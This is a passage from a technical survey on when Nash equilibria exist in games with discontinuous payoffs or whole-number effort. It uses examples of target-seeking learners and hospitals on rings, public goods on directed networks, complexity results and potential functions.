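The ring with a fixed cost fails the first of these conditions, because a player that spreads its effort over a small range around 0 almost always incurs the fixed cost. A later theorem by Paulo Monteiro and Frank Page covers the ring. It keeps the condition on the sum of payoffs and requires each strategy to have a substitute that yields almost as much whatever the other players do, even if they then deviate slightly. In the ring, each effort can serve as its own substitute, since payoffs are continuous in the neighbour's effort. The theorem therefore guarantees that a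 mixed equilibrium exists for every F. The lottery with probability 0.2 is an example of such an equilibrium.

For players with hard targets, a mixed equilibrium is a poor substitute for a stable one. In the ring with the audit, suppose reaching the target is worth 2 and a unit of effort costs 1. Each player exerting 1 or 0 with equal probability is then an equilibrium. But a player misses its target whenever both it and its neighbour exert 0, which happens a quarter of the time.

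### Better-reply security

*On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria* (Reny 1999) gives the central result on pure equilibria. A game has a pure equilibrium if strategy sets are compact and convex, each player's payoff is quasi-concave in its own strategy, and the game is better-reply secure. A game is better-reply secure if, whenever strategies approach a profile that is not an equilibrium and payoffs approach some limit, at least one player has a strategy that gives it strictly more than its limit payoff, even if the others deviate slightly from that profile.

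Two simpler conditions together imply better-reply security. A game is payoff secure if each player can almost guarantee its current payoff against slight deviations by the others. It is reciprocally upper semicontinuous if, whenever one player's payoff jumps down, another's jumps up. Price competition between two shops with the same costs satisfies both. The first condition holds because a shop that earns a profit can protect almost all of it by cutting its price slightly, and the second holds because customers who leave one shop go to the other.

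In *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games*, Carmona (2003) showed with two counterexamples that neither condition is enough alone. In the payoff-secure counterexample, two players choose numbers between 0 and 1. If player 1 chooses ½ or less, player 2's only best response is 0, but player 1's best responses to 0 are all above ½. If player 1 chooses more than ½, player 2's best responses are also above ½, but player 1's only best response to those is 0. So there is no equilibrium. Because the payoffs are always 0, 1 or 2, someone can always gain at least 1 by switching, so there is no approximate equilibrium either.

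Payoff security fails in the crowdfunding example. Suppose Ann pledges 0.2 and Ben 0.8, which is just enough to fund the project. If Ben withdraws a penny, Ann's payoff falls from 0.8 to about 0.2, and she cannot make up the difference because she has pledged her whole budget. Ben's payoff jumps up by as much as Ann's falls, so the second condition holds at this threshold. Payoffs are also quasi-concave, so Reny's theorem fails to apply only because payoff security fails.

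Reny's theorem can also establish mixed equilibria if we treat each lottery over pure strategies as a single strategy. Payoffs are then automatically quasi-concave, but payoff security in pure strategies does not always carry over to lotteries. Carmona illustrates this with a game that Sion and Wolfe published in 1957, in which player 2 pays player 1 −1, 0 or 1, depending on where their two numbers lie. The game is payoff secure in pure strategies. But even with lotteries, player 1 can guarantee no more than 1/3 on average, while player 2 cannot hold player 1 below 3/7. The game therefore has no mixed equilibrium, because the two amounts would have to be equal in one.

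Recent work still uses these conditions. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) uses a version of them for symmetric games to prove that a contest has a mixed equilibrium in which all players use the same lottery. *The Moroccan Public Procurement Game* (2025) applies Reny's result on lotteries to bidding for public contracts.

### Later refinements

Better-reply security requires a player to secure its gain with one strategy against all small deviations by the others. Andrew McLennan, Paulo Monteiro and Rabee Tourky allowed finitely many strategies in 2011, and Paulo Barelli and Idione Meneghel allowed any number in 2013. In his survey, Reny points out that Barelli and Meneghel's proof needs an additional assumption, such as convexity of the sets of securing strategies. He also introduces a weaker condition that covers all of these results. Crettez, Nessah and Tazdaït (2025) weaken that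 condition further, and their theorem also covers some games whose payoffs are not quasi-concave.

Reny gives a condition that guarantees a mixed equilibrium, and the proof is short. Suppose that every list of lotteries that is not an equilibrium has a neighborhood in which some player can always gain by switching to one of a fixed, finite set of alternatives. If the game had no equilibrium, compactness would let us combine finitely many of these sets into a single finite set that works everywhere. By Nash's theorem, the game restricted to the alternatives in this set has a mixed equilibrium. At that equilibrium, no player could gain by switching to any of the alternatives, which contradicts our choice of a set that always gives some player a profitable switch.

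An older result for pure strategies explains the two outcomes in the fixed-cost ring. In 1981 Kazuo Nishimura and James Friedman gave a condition that guarantees a pure equilibrium when payoffs are continuous, even if they are not quasi-concave. When effort is a single number, the condition requires that at every list of efforts that is not an equilibrium, some player's best responses all lie on the same side of its current effort. Payoffs in the ring become continuous if the entry cost is spread over the first 0.1 units of effort. The condition then holds with F = 0.4, so a pure equilibrium must exist. With F = 0.6 it fails when everyone exerts 0.4, because each player's best responses are then 0 and 0.6, one below 0.4 and one above.

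### Changing payoffs only at the jump

Another approach is to change the payoffs only at the points where they jump. Leo Simon and William Zame showed in 1990 that this can always be done so that a mixed equilibrium exists, if strategy sets are compact and payoffs are bounded. The new payoffs at a jump must be limits of the payoffs from nearby strategies, or averages of these limits. Bich and Laraki (2017), in *On the existence of approximate equilibria and sharing rule solutions*, proved that if payoffs are also quasi-concave in each player's own strategy, a pure equilibrium can be obtained without averaging.

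In the crowdfunding example, an equilibrium exists if the rule is changed so that the project is funded only when pledges exceed 1. Ann pledging 0.2 and Ben pledging 0.8 is then an equilibrium, although the project fails. They receive 0.2 and 0.8 of the bonus. Ann would lose by pledging less and cannot pledge more. Ben would get a smaller share if he pledged less and would trigger the funding if he pledged more.

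A similar change gives the ring with the audit an equilibrium, although the ring is a target game and the theorems do not apply to it directly. If a neighbour who exerts exactly ½ provides half a unit of help instead of a full unit, everyone exerting ½ is an equilibrium, even though the jump remains.

In many applications the rule at a tie is a modelling convention, so the modeller can change it freely. Bich and Laraki discuss a game in which two psychologists choose where to open offices along a highway of length 4. The Californian must locate between 0 and 3, and the Oregonian between 3 and 4. Clients go to the nearer office, and if both open at the state line, at 3, each gets half of the clients. There is no equilibrium, because the Californian wants to be as close to the line as possible without being on it. If each instead serves their own side when both are at the line, both opening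 there is an equilibrium.

*All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) objects that conditions such as better-reply security exclude exactly the discontinuities that matter. It keeps the payoffs but also allows lotteries that are only finitely additive, meaning that probabilities add up over finitely many separate events but not necessarily over infinitely many. In the ring with a strict target, such a lottery can place all its probability above 2/3 but none above any given number greater than 2/3. This gives a precise meaning to contributing just over 2/3, but a hospital cannot use such a lottery to set its labelling budget.

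## Why whole-number effort can leave no equilibrium

Effort often comes in whole units. A learner takes three samples or four, and a hospital may have to book radiologists for whole sessions. Restricting effort to whole units can remove a game's only equilibrium, even if results are well-behaved for fractional efforts.

In the earlier example, each of the three hospitals has a target of 900 useful scans. Every scan a hospital labels is worth half a scan to the next one, and in equilibrium each labels 600. Now suppose they can only label in batches of 500. If its neighbour labels 500, a hospital gets the equivalent of 250 and still needs 650, so it labels 1,000. If the neighbour labels 1,000, the hospital needs only 400 more and labels 500. With no help, it needs 900 and labels 1,000. In an equilibrium every hospital would therefore label 500 or 1,000, and the two amounts would have to alternate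 around the ring. Three hospitals cannot alternate, so there is no equilibrium, although the ratio c₁/c₂ is only 0.5. With batches of 300 there would still be an equilibrium, because each hospital could label exactly 600.

### Stepping over the diagonal

Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply when effort comes in whole numbers, because the set of possible efforts isn't convex. The hospitals, for example, can label 500 or 1,000 scans but not 600. The theorem's other conditions hold. The whole numbers from 0 to some limit form a finite set, which is compact. Every map on that set is continuous, because different whole numbers are at least one unit apart, so a small enough change in effort is no change at all.

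The drawing used earlier for Brouwer's theorem shows the effect. If all three hospitals label the same number x, the exact best response is 900 − 0.5x, a line that crosses the diagonal at 600. If they must label in batches of 500, the line becomes a set of separate points. The best response is 1,000 at x = 0 and x = 500, above the diagonal, and 500 at x = 1,000, below the diagonal, so it never equals x.

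Letting x take any value doesn't help if hospitals still round their response up to a full batch. The set is convex again, but the response is no longer continuous, because it drops from 1,000 to 500 at x = 800.

### Three learners with one sample each

Blum and colleagues prove that a learning problem can lack a stable equilibrium when effort must be a whole number. In their example, each of three learners takes either no sample or one, and each wants an accuracy of 1. The smooth ring in which a sample also reveals the next player's label is the fractional version of this example.

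As in the smooth version, a coin toss gives each learner one of two possible points and also sets the label of the next learner's point. Learner 1's point is 0 or 1, learner 2's is 2 or 3, and learner 3's is 4 or 5. If a learner has the lower of its two points, the next learner's point is labeled 0, and otherwise it is labeled 1.

Suppose learner 1 takes a sample and finds point 1 with the label 0. This determines learner 1's label. Since 1 is the higher of its two points, learner 2's label must be 1. The model's prediction for learner 3 can only be a guess.

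So a learner has accuracy 1 if it or the learner before it takes a sample, and ½ otherwise. Nobody would want a second sample, since it would be the same point again. That leaves eight combinations to check:

| Samples taken | Combinations | Why it is not an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | All three learners miss their target |
| One | 3 | The learner just before the contributor misses its target |
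| Two | 3 | Everyone meets the target, but one contributor comes right after the other and could stop |
| Three | 1 | Everyone meets the target, and any of them could stop |

If the learners adjust one at a time, they cycle. Suppose learners 1 and 2 are sampling. Learner 2 stops, because learner 1's sample is enough for it. Learner 3 loses its help and starts sampling, which allows learner 1 to stop. That leaves learner 2 without help, so it starts again, learner 3 stops, and learner 1 starts. After these six changes, learners 1 and 2 are sampling again.

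The same table applies to any target above ½, because accuracy is always either ½ or 1. The smooth ring had no equilibrium only when the target was exactly 1, so for targets between ½ and 1, restricting effort to whole numbers is the only reason no equilibrium exists.

### Odd and even totals

Blum and colleagues also give a version with no equilibrium in which learners can take as many samples as they like, so the failure does not depend on allowing only a few. Each learner has d points, where d is at least 2, and each sample lands on one of them at random. As before, a point's position reveals the label of the matching point of the next learner. A sample from the neighbour is therefore worth exactly as much to a learner as one of its own.

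If a learner and its neighbour take n samples between them, the chance that they have settled nothing about a given point is (1 − 1/d)^n. The model guesses such points, so the learner's expected accuracy is

1 − ½(1 − 1/d)^n, with n = θ_i + θ_(i−1).

Let m be the smallest whole number of samples that reaches the target. Each learner then needs θ_i + θ_(i−1) to be at least m. If every one of these sums is exactly m, then

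θ₁ + θ₃ = θ₂ + θ₁ = θ₃ + θ₂ = m.

The first equality gives θ₃ = θ₂ and the second gives θ₁ = θ₃, so all three efforts equal m/2. For odd m this isn't a whole number.

With d = 2, each further sample halves the remaining error:

| Samples from learner and neighbour | Accuracy | Targets that need this many | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | Above 0.5, up to 0.75 | None |
| 2 | 0.875 | Above 0.75, up to 0.875 | (1, 1, 1) |
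| 3 | 0.9375 | Above 0.875, up to 0.9375 | None |
| 4 | 0.96875 | Above 0.9375, up to 0.96875 | (2, 2, 2) |

An accuracy target of 0.85 requires two samples. If each learner takes one, all have an accuracy of 0.875, and a learner that took none would fall to 0.75, so (1, 1, 1) is an equilibrium. A target of 0.9 requires three samples, so no learner reaches it at (1, 1, 1). If learner 1 takes a second sample, learners 1 and 2 reach the target, but learner 3 still has only two samples to draw on. If learner 3 then takes a second sample, learner 1 has four to draw on and can go back to taking one.

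Raising the target thus alternately destroys and restores the equilibrium. Blum and colleagues use this to find, for any d, a target with no equilibrium. If a target μ gives an even m, the target (1 − 1/d)μ + 1/d requires exactly one more sample. For d = 2, this turns 0.85 into 0.925, which needs three samples.

The proof has a small gap. It relies on the claim that a learner with more than m samples available can take one fewer, so every sum must be exactly m in an equilibrium. But a learner that takes no samples cannot take fewer, even if its neighbour takes more than m. Suppose learner 1 takes none. It can meet its target only if learner 3 takes at least m. Learner 2 gets no help from learner 1, so its best response is exactly m. Those m samples are enough for learner 3, so its best response is 0, which contradicts the requirement that it take at least m. No equilibrium can therefore include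 a learner that takes no samples, and the theorem holds.

The target of 0.9 has an equilibrium again if fractional effort represents a lottery between consecutive whole numbers. Each learner exerts about 1.21, taking one sample with probability 0.79 and two with probability 0.21. But accuracy is 0.9 only on average, so this equilibrium does not suit a learner that needs 0.9 whatever the outcome of the lottery. With probability 0.62, a learner and its neighbour both take a single sample, and the accuracy is then 0.875.

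### Public goods on one-way networks

Economists know the three learners' game in another form. Papadimitriou and Peng also study a version of their one-way networks in which each player either buys a good at a fixed price or goes without. One-way links fit cases such as cleaner air, which benefits the city downwind but not the one upwind. In the simplest version, one copy of the good is enough, so a player buys exactly when no one whose purchase would benefit it has bought. On a one-way ring of three players, this is the learners' game with zero or one sample each.

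In a one-way cycle with no other links, buyers and non-buyers must alternate, so a cycle with an odd number of players has no pure equilibrium. When all links are mutual, a pure equilibrium always exists. We can find one by picking buyers one at a time, skipping anyone linked to an earlier buyer, until nobody is left. Every non-buyer is then linked to a buyer and gets help from it. With one-way links this method can fail, because the link may point from the non-buyer to the buyer, which gives the non-buyer no help.

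*Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) characterises the all-or-nothing equilibria using kernels, a concept from graph theory. A set of players is a kernel if no member helps another member and every outsider gets help from at least one member. The buyers in an all-or-nothing equilibrium form a kernel, and every kernel gives such an equilibrium. *More on discrete convexity* (2023) traces the idea to Charles Bouton's 1901 analysis of Nim, and notes that a one-way cycle has two kernels if it has an even number of players and none if the number is odd. Moses Richardson proved that a network without odd one-way cycles always has a kernel.

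### Why existence is hard to decide

A network with an odd cycle can still have an equilibrium, because a player outside the cycle may help someone in it. Suppose an outside player buys the good and helps one member of a three-player cycle. That member doesn't buy, so the next one does, and the last one doesn't. None of them would now gain by changing their choice. Whether a cycle prevents an equilibrium therefore depends on what the players around it do, and their choices may depend on other cycles.

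Papadimitriou and Peng prove that deciding whether such a network has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete. We can quickly check whether a proposed set of buyers is an equilibrium, but nobody knows a method that quickly decides, for every network, whether one exists. Such a method would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

The proof turns a standard NP-complete logic problem into a network. The problem is to decide whether the letters in a list of clauses, such as "A or not B or C", can each be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

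- For each letter, two players help each other, so exactly one of them buys. Which one it is stands for true or false. A one-way path, along which buyers and non-buyers alternate, carries the choice to the clauses that use the letter.
- For each clause, three players represent its conditions, and all three help a fourth. The fourth buys only if none of them does. It helps a fifth player, which therefore buys exactly when at least one condition holds.
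- The fifth player helps one member of a three-player ring. If it buys, the ring settles. If it doesn't, the ring is on its own and has no equilibrium.

The network as a whole has an equilibrium exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast test for equilibria would solve the puzzle too. Huang and colleagues point out that Václav Chvátal had already proved the equivalent result for kernels in 1973.

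### Three easy cases

Papadimitriou and Peng then let further copies of the good have value. A player's benefit X(t) depends on the number t of copies that it and its helpers buy, and never falls as t rises. Each copy costs p, and all players have the same X. They leave aside ties between buying and not buying. Three kinds of benefit make the decision easy:

- *Flat:* the first copy is worth no more than p. It is then an equilibrium for nobody to buy.
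- *Steep:* every additional copy is worth at least p. It is then an equilibrium for everybody to buy.
- *Alternating:* another copy is worth its price if an even number of helpers buy, and not if an odd number do. Write s_i = 1 if player i buys and 0 if it doesn't. Each player's best response then requires s_i plus the sum of its helpers' s_j to be odd. This is a system of linear equations in arithmetic modulo 2, which ordinary elimination solves quickly.

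An equilibrium always exists in the flat and steep cases but may not exist in the alternating case. On the three-player ring, the equations require s₁ + s₃, s₂ + s₁ and s₃ + s₂ to all be odd. Three odd numbers have an odd total, but these add up to 2(s₁ + s₂ + s₃), which is even. So the ring has no equilibrium, and elimination shows this without trying every combination.

For every other benefit of this type, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete. The proof uses much the same network, with different logic problems for different shapes of X. In some cases it adds players whom nobody helps and who always buy, so that everyone else starts with some copies.

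### Divisible goods and mixed equilibria

If players can buy any fraction of the good, the outcome depends on how contributions combine. Papadimitriou and Peng compare three rules:

| What a player benefits from | Pure equilibrium | How hard it is to find one |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the contributions | Always exists | PPAD-hard |
| The largest contribution | May not exist | PPAD-hard to find even a mixed one |
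| The smallest contribution | Always exists | Trivial, since nobody contributes |

When payoffs depend on the sum of contributions, allowing fractional effort gives the three-player ring an equilibrium. Huang and colleagues show that the only equilibrium is for each player to supply half of what it would supply alone, and that players who keep responding to each other need not return there after a small disturbance. If each player needs a total of 1 and one player moves from 0.5 to 0.6, the next responds with 0.4, the one after that with 0.6, and the deviation travels around the ring without shrinking. When payoffs depend on the largest contribution instead, a ring with an odd number of players has no equilibrium even with fractional effort.

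When the good is indivisible, Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium, in which each player buys with some probability. Papadimitriou and Peng prove that finding one is PPAD-hard, and so is finding an approximate one if the permitted error ε is below some small, unspecified constant. *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games* (Do Dinh and Hollender, 2024) gives an explicit bound for the version in which one copy is enough. If the good is worth 1 and costs p, and players may use any choice whose expected payoff is within ε of the best, the problem is PPAD-hard for every fixed ε below the smaller of p and 1 − p. When p is ½, this covers every error below ½, whereas combining earlier results had covered only errors below 1/48.

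The bound cannot be improved, because allowing larger errors makes the problem trivial. A player can gain at most p by stopping when everyone buys, and at most 1 − p by buying when nobody does. One of these two outcomes is therefore an approximate equilibrium whenever ε is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p. So on large networks, no known fast method is guaranteed to do better than one of these two outcomes.

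### Limits on sharing

In these games a buyer automatically helps everyone it is linked to. In *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing*, Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues (2025) let a buyer help at most k others of its choice, as when the owner of a subscription may share it with a limited number of friends. The three-player ring still has no pure equilibrium, because each player has only one other to help.

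In other networks, a limit can create an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 can help players 2 and 3, player 2 can help 3 and 4, player 3 can help 4, and player 4 can help 1. Without a limit, there is no equilibrium. If player 1 buys, players 2 and 3 don't, so player 4 buys, and player 1 would do better to stop. If player 1 doesn't buy, player 2 has no help and buys. Players 3 and 4 then don't buy, so player 1 has no help and would do better to buy. With a limit of k = 1, player 1 can buy and share with player 2, while player 3 buys and shares with player 4. This is an equilibrium because neither buyer gets help and both non-buyers do.

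Deligkas and colleagues find that with k = 1, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete in general, but there is a fast method if every player can reach every other along the links. With k at least 2, the problem is NP-complete even then. The construction by Do Dinh and Hollender implies that finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every k of at least 2.

For k = 1, a mixed equilibrium is easy to find. Each player first picks one other player with whom it would share the good. A player whom nobody picked must buy, and the player it picked need not. The procedure removes both and repeats until every remaining player has another who would share with it. The remaining players then form separate one-way cycles, in which everyone buys with the same probability. If the good costs c and going without it means a loss of 1, that probability is 1 − c.

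### Why Nash's theorem does not rescue the target game

Nash's theorem does not guarantee a mixed equilibrium in the three learners' game, even though each learner has only two choices. The theorem assumes that each player has a numerical payoff and maximises its average. A learner with a hard target cares first about meeting it and only then about effort. Economists call such a ranking lexicographic, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

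*Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) shows that games with lexicographic rankings need not have a mixed equilibrium. Any equilibrium must also be an equilibrium when players care only about their top priority, and the lower priorities may rule out all of those. *Endogenous games with goals* (2013) gives an example with two players and two choices each, and proves that no ordinary game with numerical payoffs can represent some of these rankings.

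The ring has no mixed equilibrium for the same reason. Suppose each learner wants the highest possible chance of meeting its target and, after that, the lowest average effort. A learner can guarantee its target by sampling for certain, so in an equilibrium every learner must be certain to meet its target. Because the learners draw their lotteries independently, this requires either the learner or the one before it to sample for certain, so at least two of the three must do so. One of these two comes right after the other, so it could stop sampling and still be certain of its target, as in the table's case of two samples.

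Nash's theorem does apply if meeting the target has a finite value. Let b be the reward for being served, which happens if a player or its neighbour contributes, and let c be the cost of contributing, with c below b. A player that contributes gets b − c for certain. If its neighbour contributes with probability q, a player that doesn't contribute gets qb on average. The two are equal when

q = 1 − c/b.

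If all three players contribute with this probability, each is indifferent between contributing and not contributing, so this is a mixed equilibrium. It is also the only one. If some player contributed with a higher probability, the next player would not contribute, the one after that would contribute for certain, and the original player would then do best to contribute nothing, which is a contradiction. A lower probability leads to a contradiction in the same way.

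A player goes unserved if neither it nor its neighbour contributes, which has probability (c/b)². If the reward is ten times the cost, each player contributes with probability 0.9 and goes unserved one time in a hundred. The equilibrium is also wasteful, because the players make 2.7 contributions on average when two are always enough to serve everyone. Each player's expected payoff is b − c, the same as it would get by contributing and ignoring the others.

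Raising the reward b doesn't turn this into a solution for players with hard targets. For any finite b, a player that stays out goes unserved with probability c/b and then forgoes b. Its average loss is therefore c, which equals the effort it saves. As b grows, the probability of contributing approaches 1 and the risk of going unserved approaches 0. In the limit everyone contributes for certain, so any player could stay out, save its effort and still meet its target. The limit is therefore not a stable equilibrium.

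## When whole-number effort still allows an exact or approximate equilibrium

The whole-number games without an equilibrium all contained a one-way ring with an odd number of players. If help flows equally in both directions, an exact equilibrium often exists. Smaller units of effort, or lotteries between neighbouring whole numbers, can bring some of the remaining games close to an equilibrium. In large games where no player has much influence on any other, a pure equilibrium always exists if we ignore small gains.

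### Mutual links

In the earlier network example, each player either buys a good or goes without, and one copy among a player and its neighbours is enough. If all links are mutual, we can find an equilibrium by picking buyers one at a time and skipping anyone linked to an earlier buyer. The buyers then form a maximal independent set, meaning that no two buyers are linked and everyone else is linked to at least one buyer.

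The procedure can produce any maximal independent set, so every such set gives an equilibrium. As Huang and colleagues note, Bramoullé and Kranton showed that these sets describe all equilibria in which each player supplies either its full stand-alone amount or nothing.

The same network can have very different equilibria. If a central player is linked to four others who are not linked to each other, there are two equilibria. In the first, only the central player buys, and in the second, only the other four buy.

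### Linear results in whole units

An equilibrium also exists if players can contribute any whole number of units and results are linear, u = Wθ. Assume that no weight is negative, that a unit of own effort is worth 1 (W_ii = 1) and that help is symmetric (W_ij = W_ji). Now consider the function

P(θ) = Σ_i (μ_i + ½ − η)θ_i − ½θᵀWθ,

where η is a small positive number and θᵀWθ is the sum of W_ij θ_i θ_j over all i and j, including i = j. A list of whole-number efforts that maximizes P is a stable equilibrium.

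To see why, suppose player i adds one unit. The first sum rises by μ_i + ½ − η. In θᵀWθ, player i's effort appears alongside player j's twice, once with the weight W_ij and once with W_ji. These are equal, so half of θᵀWθ rises by exactly u_i(θ) + ½. The ½ cancels, and P changes by

μ_i − η − u_i(θ).

If player i instead removes a unit, the same calculation shows that P changes by

(u_i(θ) − 1) − μ_i + η.

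At a maximum, neither change can be positive. Hence

u_i(θ) ≥ μ_i − η, and u_i(θ) − 1 ≤ μ_i − η.

If player i cut one unit, the result would be u_i(θ) − 1, which is below the target, so nobody can cut. The other inequality means that nobody misses a target by more than η.

If η is small enough, every player meets their target. A maximum always exists because the squared efforts in θᵀWθ outweigh everything else when efforts are large. At a maximum, each player i exerts at most μ_i + 1, so there are only finitely many possible combinations of efforts and finitely many results. We can therefore choose η smaller than the gap between any target and the next possible result below it.

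The number η breaks ties. For a single player with a target of 1 and η = 0, P equals 1 at efforts of both 1 and 2, but only an effort of 1 is an equilibrium.

Blum and colleagues point out that linear results are not well-behaved on the whole numbers, where slopes are undefined, so their existence theorem does not cover this game. Their example with rewards for discovered cases has symmetric weights, so it has an equilibrium even if samples are indivisible. If a unit of a player's own effort is worth W_ii instead of 1, we only need to replace the ½ in the first sum with ½W_ii.

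### Three hospitals that help each other

In the one-way ring, each scan a hospital labels is worth half a scan to the next hospital. Suppose it is instead worth a quarter of a scan to each of the other two. The total help is the same, and if hospitals can label any number of scans, each again labels 600 in equilibrium.

With batches of 500, the one-way ring had no equilibrium, but the mutual version has one in which two hospitals label 1,000 scans each and the third labels 500. The third has 500 + 250 + 250 = 1,000 useful scans, which meets the target of 900. Each of the others has 1,000 + 250 + 125 = 1,375 and would fall to 875 if it labelled one batch fewer.

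The table measures everything in batches, so the target is 1.8. It shows P for two values of η.

| Batches labelled | P with η = 0.01 | P with η = 0.1 | Lowest result | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 4.62 | 4.35 | 1.5 | No, all miss the target |
| 2, 1, 1 | 4.91 | 4.55 | 1.75 | No, two just miss the target |
| 2, 2, 1 | 4.95 | 4.50 | 2 | Yes |
| 2, 2, 2 | 4.74 | 4.20 | 3 | No, any of them can cut |

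All results in this game are multiples of 0.25, so the highest result that misses the target is 1.75, which is 0.05 too low. P is highest at the equilibrium when η = 0.01, but η = 0.1 is too large and makes P highest where two hospitals narrowly miss the target.

The derivation fails for the one-way ring because W_ij and W_ji differ. When a player in the ring adds a unit, P changes according to the average of the help the player receives and the help it gives, but the player's target depends only on the help it receives. No other function could replace P, because the players can adjust in a cycle, and a function that rose at every adjustment could not return to its starting value at the end of the cycle.

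Multiplying a player's result and target by the same positive number doesn't change the game, so the weights only need to be symmetric after some such rescaling. This is always possible for two players who help each other, even at different rates. For three players who all help each other, it is possible if W₁₂W₂₃W₃₁ = W₁₃W₃₂W₂₁, so that the product of the weights is the same in both directions around the triangle. It is impossible in the one-way ring, where the product is w³ in one direction and 0 in the other.

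### Potential functions

P is a potential function, a single function of everyone's choices that rises whenever one player makes a change it prefers. In the target game, P rises when a player that misses its target adds a unit, and when a player that can spare a unit drops it. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley began the systematic study of games with potential functions in 1996.

If a game has finitely many outcomes and a potential, the outcome with the highest potential is an equilibrium, because any change that benefits a player would raise the potential further. This holds without convexity or continuity, so it applies when effort comes in whole numbers. The potential also rules out cycles when players adjust one at a time.

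The outcome with the highest potential is not necessarily the best one. In the network where players buy or go without, P equals (1 − η) times the number of buyers, minus the number of links between buyers. P is therefore highest when the buyers form the largest possible independent set. In the network with one central player, P is highest at the equilibrium where all four outer players buy, although one purchase by the central player would serve everyone.

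When effort is continuous, a potential can also show whether an equilibrium is unique. In *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2011) combine potentials with matrix theory and find that uniqueness depends on the lowest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the network. In the linear target game, if the lowest eigenvalue of W is positive, the continuous version of P has a single peak and there is one equilibrium. The three hospitals that help each other meet this condition, so they have one equilibrium when effort is continuous. With batches of 500 they have three, because any one of them can be the hospital that labels less.

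### Paying contributors from a fixed budget

Potentials also exist in games where contributions do not simply add up. In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) study a platform with a budget B for attracting contributions, such as datasets. Each person i either joins at a private cost c_i < B or stays out. If the set S of people joins, the platform gets a value v(S). Another contributor never lowers this value but adds less when more people have already joined.

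Under one payment rule, the platform pays each contributor i

B × (v(S) − v(S without i)) / v(S).

Person i gains by joining if this payment exceeds c_i, which we can rearrange as

(1 − c_i/B) v(S) > v(S without i).

If we multiply both sides by 1 − c_j/B for every other contributor j, each side becomes a value of the same function:

Φ(S) = v(S) × the product of (1 − c_j/B) over everyone in S.

A person therefore gains by joining exactly when joining raises Φ and, by the same steps with the inequality reversed, gains by leaving exactly when leaving raises Φ. A small adjustment handles sets with no value, so a pure equilibrium always exists.

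Suppose the budget is 10 and two people, Ada and Max, have costs of 2 and 3. Either one's data alone is worth 6, and together their data is worth 8. If both join, each receives 10 × 2/8 = 2.5, which covers Ada's cost but not Max's. Φ is 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 for Ada alone, 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 for Max alone and 8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 4.48 for both. In equilibrium only Ada joins, and this is also where Φ is highest.

Under a different payment rule, the game can lack a pure equilibrium. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the value over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined. In many related models, payments based on Shapley values guarantee a pure equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues show that this guarantee fails when the platform divides a fixed budget in proportion to Shapley values, even if every cost is a tiny share of the budget.

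The counterexample has four people. One of them always wants to be in, and the other three, A, B and C, can cycle in the same way as the three learners. If A is in, B joins and A leaves. Then C joins and B leaves, and then A joins and C leaves.

### Responding to a total

Tarski's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, even without continuity, when best responses rise with other people's effort. It does not apply when players do less as others do more, as in the target game. In 1985 William Novshek argued that an equilibrium still exists in this case if each player chooses from an interval and responds only to the sum of the others' choices. In *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* (2005), Kukushkin doubts that Novshek's argument amounts to a proof. Kukushkin's own rigorous version of the argument, from 1994, also covers discrete choices.

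Suppose several hospitals pool their labeled scans, and hospital i values a scan from another hospital w_i times as much as one of its own. The hospitals can differ in w_i and in their targets. Each hospital's best response depends only on the total number of scans the others label, and falls as that total rises. An equilibrium therefore exists even if the hospitals label scans in batches.

Kukushkin's 2005 theorem replaces the plain sum with a weighted one. Each player's best response must move in only one direction as that player's weighted sum of the others' choices rises. The weights must also be reciprocal, meaning that player i gives j's choice the same weight as j gives i's. In his example, the owners of neighbouring parking lots decide how much lighting to install. Some of the light falls on the other lots and lowers their insurance costs too. The weights are reciprocal because they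 depend mainly on the distance between two lots. An equilibrium exists even if only certain amounts of lighting are technically possible.

The symmetric target game is a special case of the theorem. The theorem also allows each player to have a different set of possible efforts, so one hospital could label in batches of 500 and another in batches of 300.

In *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games*, Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk use a weaker kind of potential to prove similar results for a broad class of aggregates. One application is competition between firms that produce in indivisible units. In *Aggregative games and best-reply potentials*, Jensen extends the approach, for example to players who respond to a combination of the mean and variance of everyone's choices. His theorem does not require convex strategy sets or quasi-concave payoffs.

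Kukushkin (2015), in *Cournot tâtonnement in aggregative games with monotone best responses*, proves a version of Jensen's theorem that allows best responses to jump. He places it between Brouwer's theorem, which uses only continuity, and Tarski's, which uses only order.

The aggregate has to be a single number. Kukushkin gives an example with three players and two choices each, where the aggregates are lists of numbers and no equilibrium exists. This example is the three learners' ring in different notation.

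Kukushkin notes that an equilibrium also exists if each player responds to the largest contribution among its neighbours rather than to the sum of their contributions, as long as all links are mutual. With one-way links, rings with an odd number of players had no equilibrium under that rule, even when effort was continuous.

### Smaller units

If no exact equilibrium exists in whole units, we can round a continuous one. Suppose a stable equilibrium has fractional efforts, and k players must now choose multiples of some unit h. If each player rounds up to the next multiple, all players still meet their targets, because more effort never lowers a result.

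How much could one player now cut? By undoing its own rounding, it saves less than h. The other k − 1 players have together added less than (k − 1)h. If results are well-behaved, this lowers the player's best response by at most c₁/c₂ times as much. The player can therefore cut by less than

h(1 + (k − 1)c₁/c₂).

The slope bounds must hold on a slightly larger box, which extends h beyond each player's stand-alone effort, because rounding up can take a player past that effort.

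For the three hospitals in the one-way ring, c₁/c₂ is 0.5, so the possible cut is less than 2h. If they agree that savings of up to 20 scans are not worth pursuing, batches of 10 scans are small enough. Rounding to the nearest multiple would change efforts less, but some players might then miss their targets.

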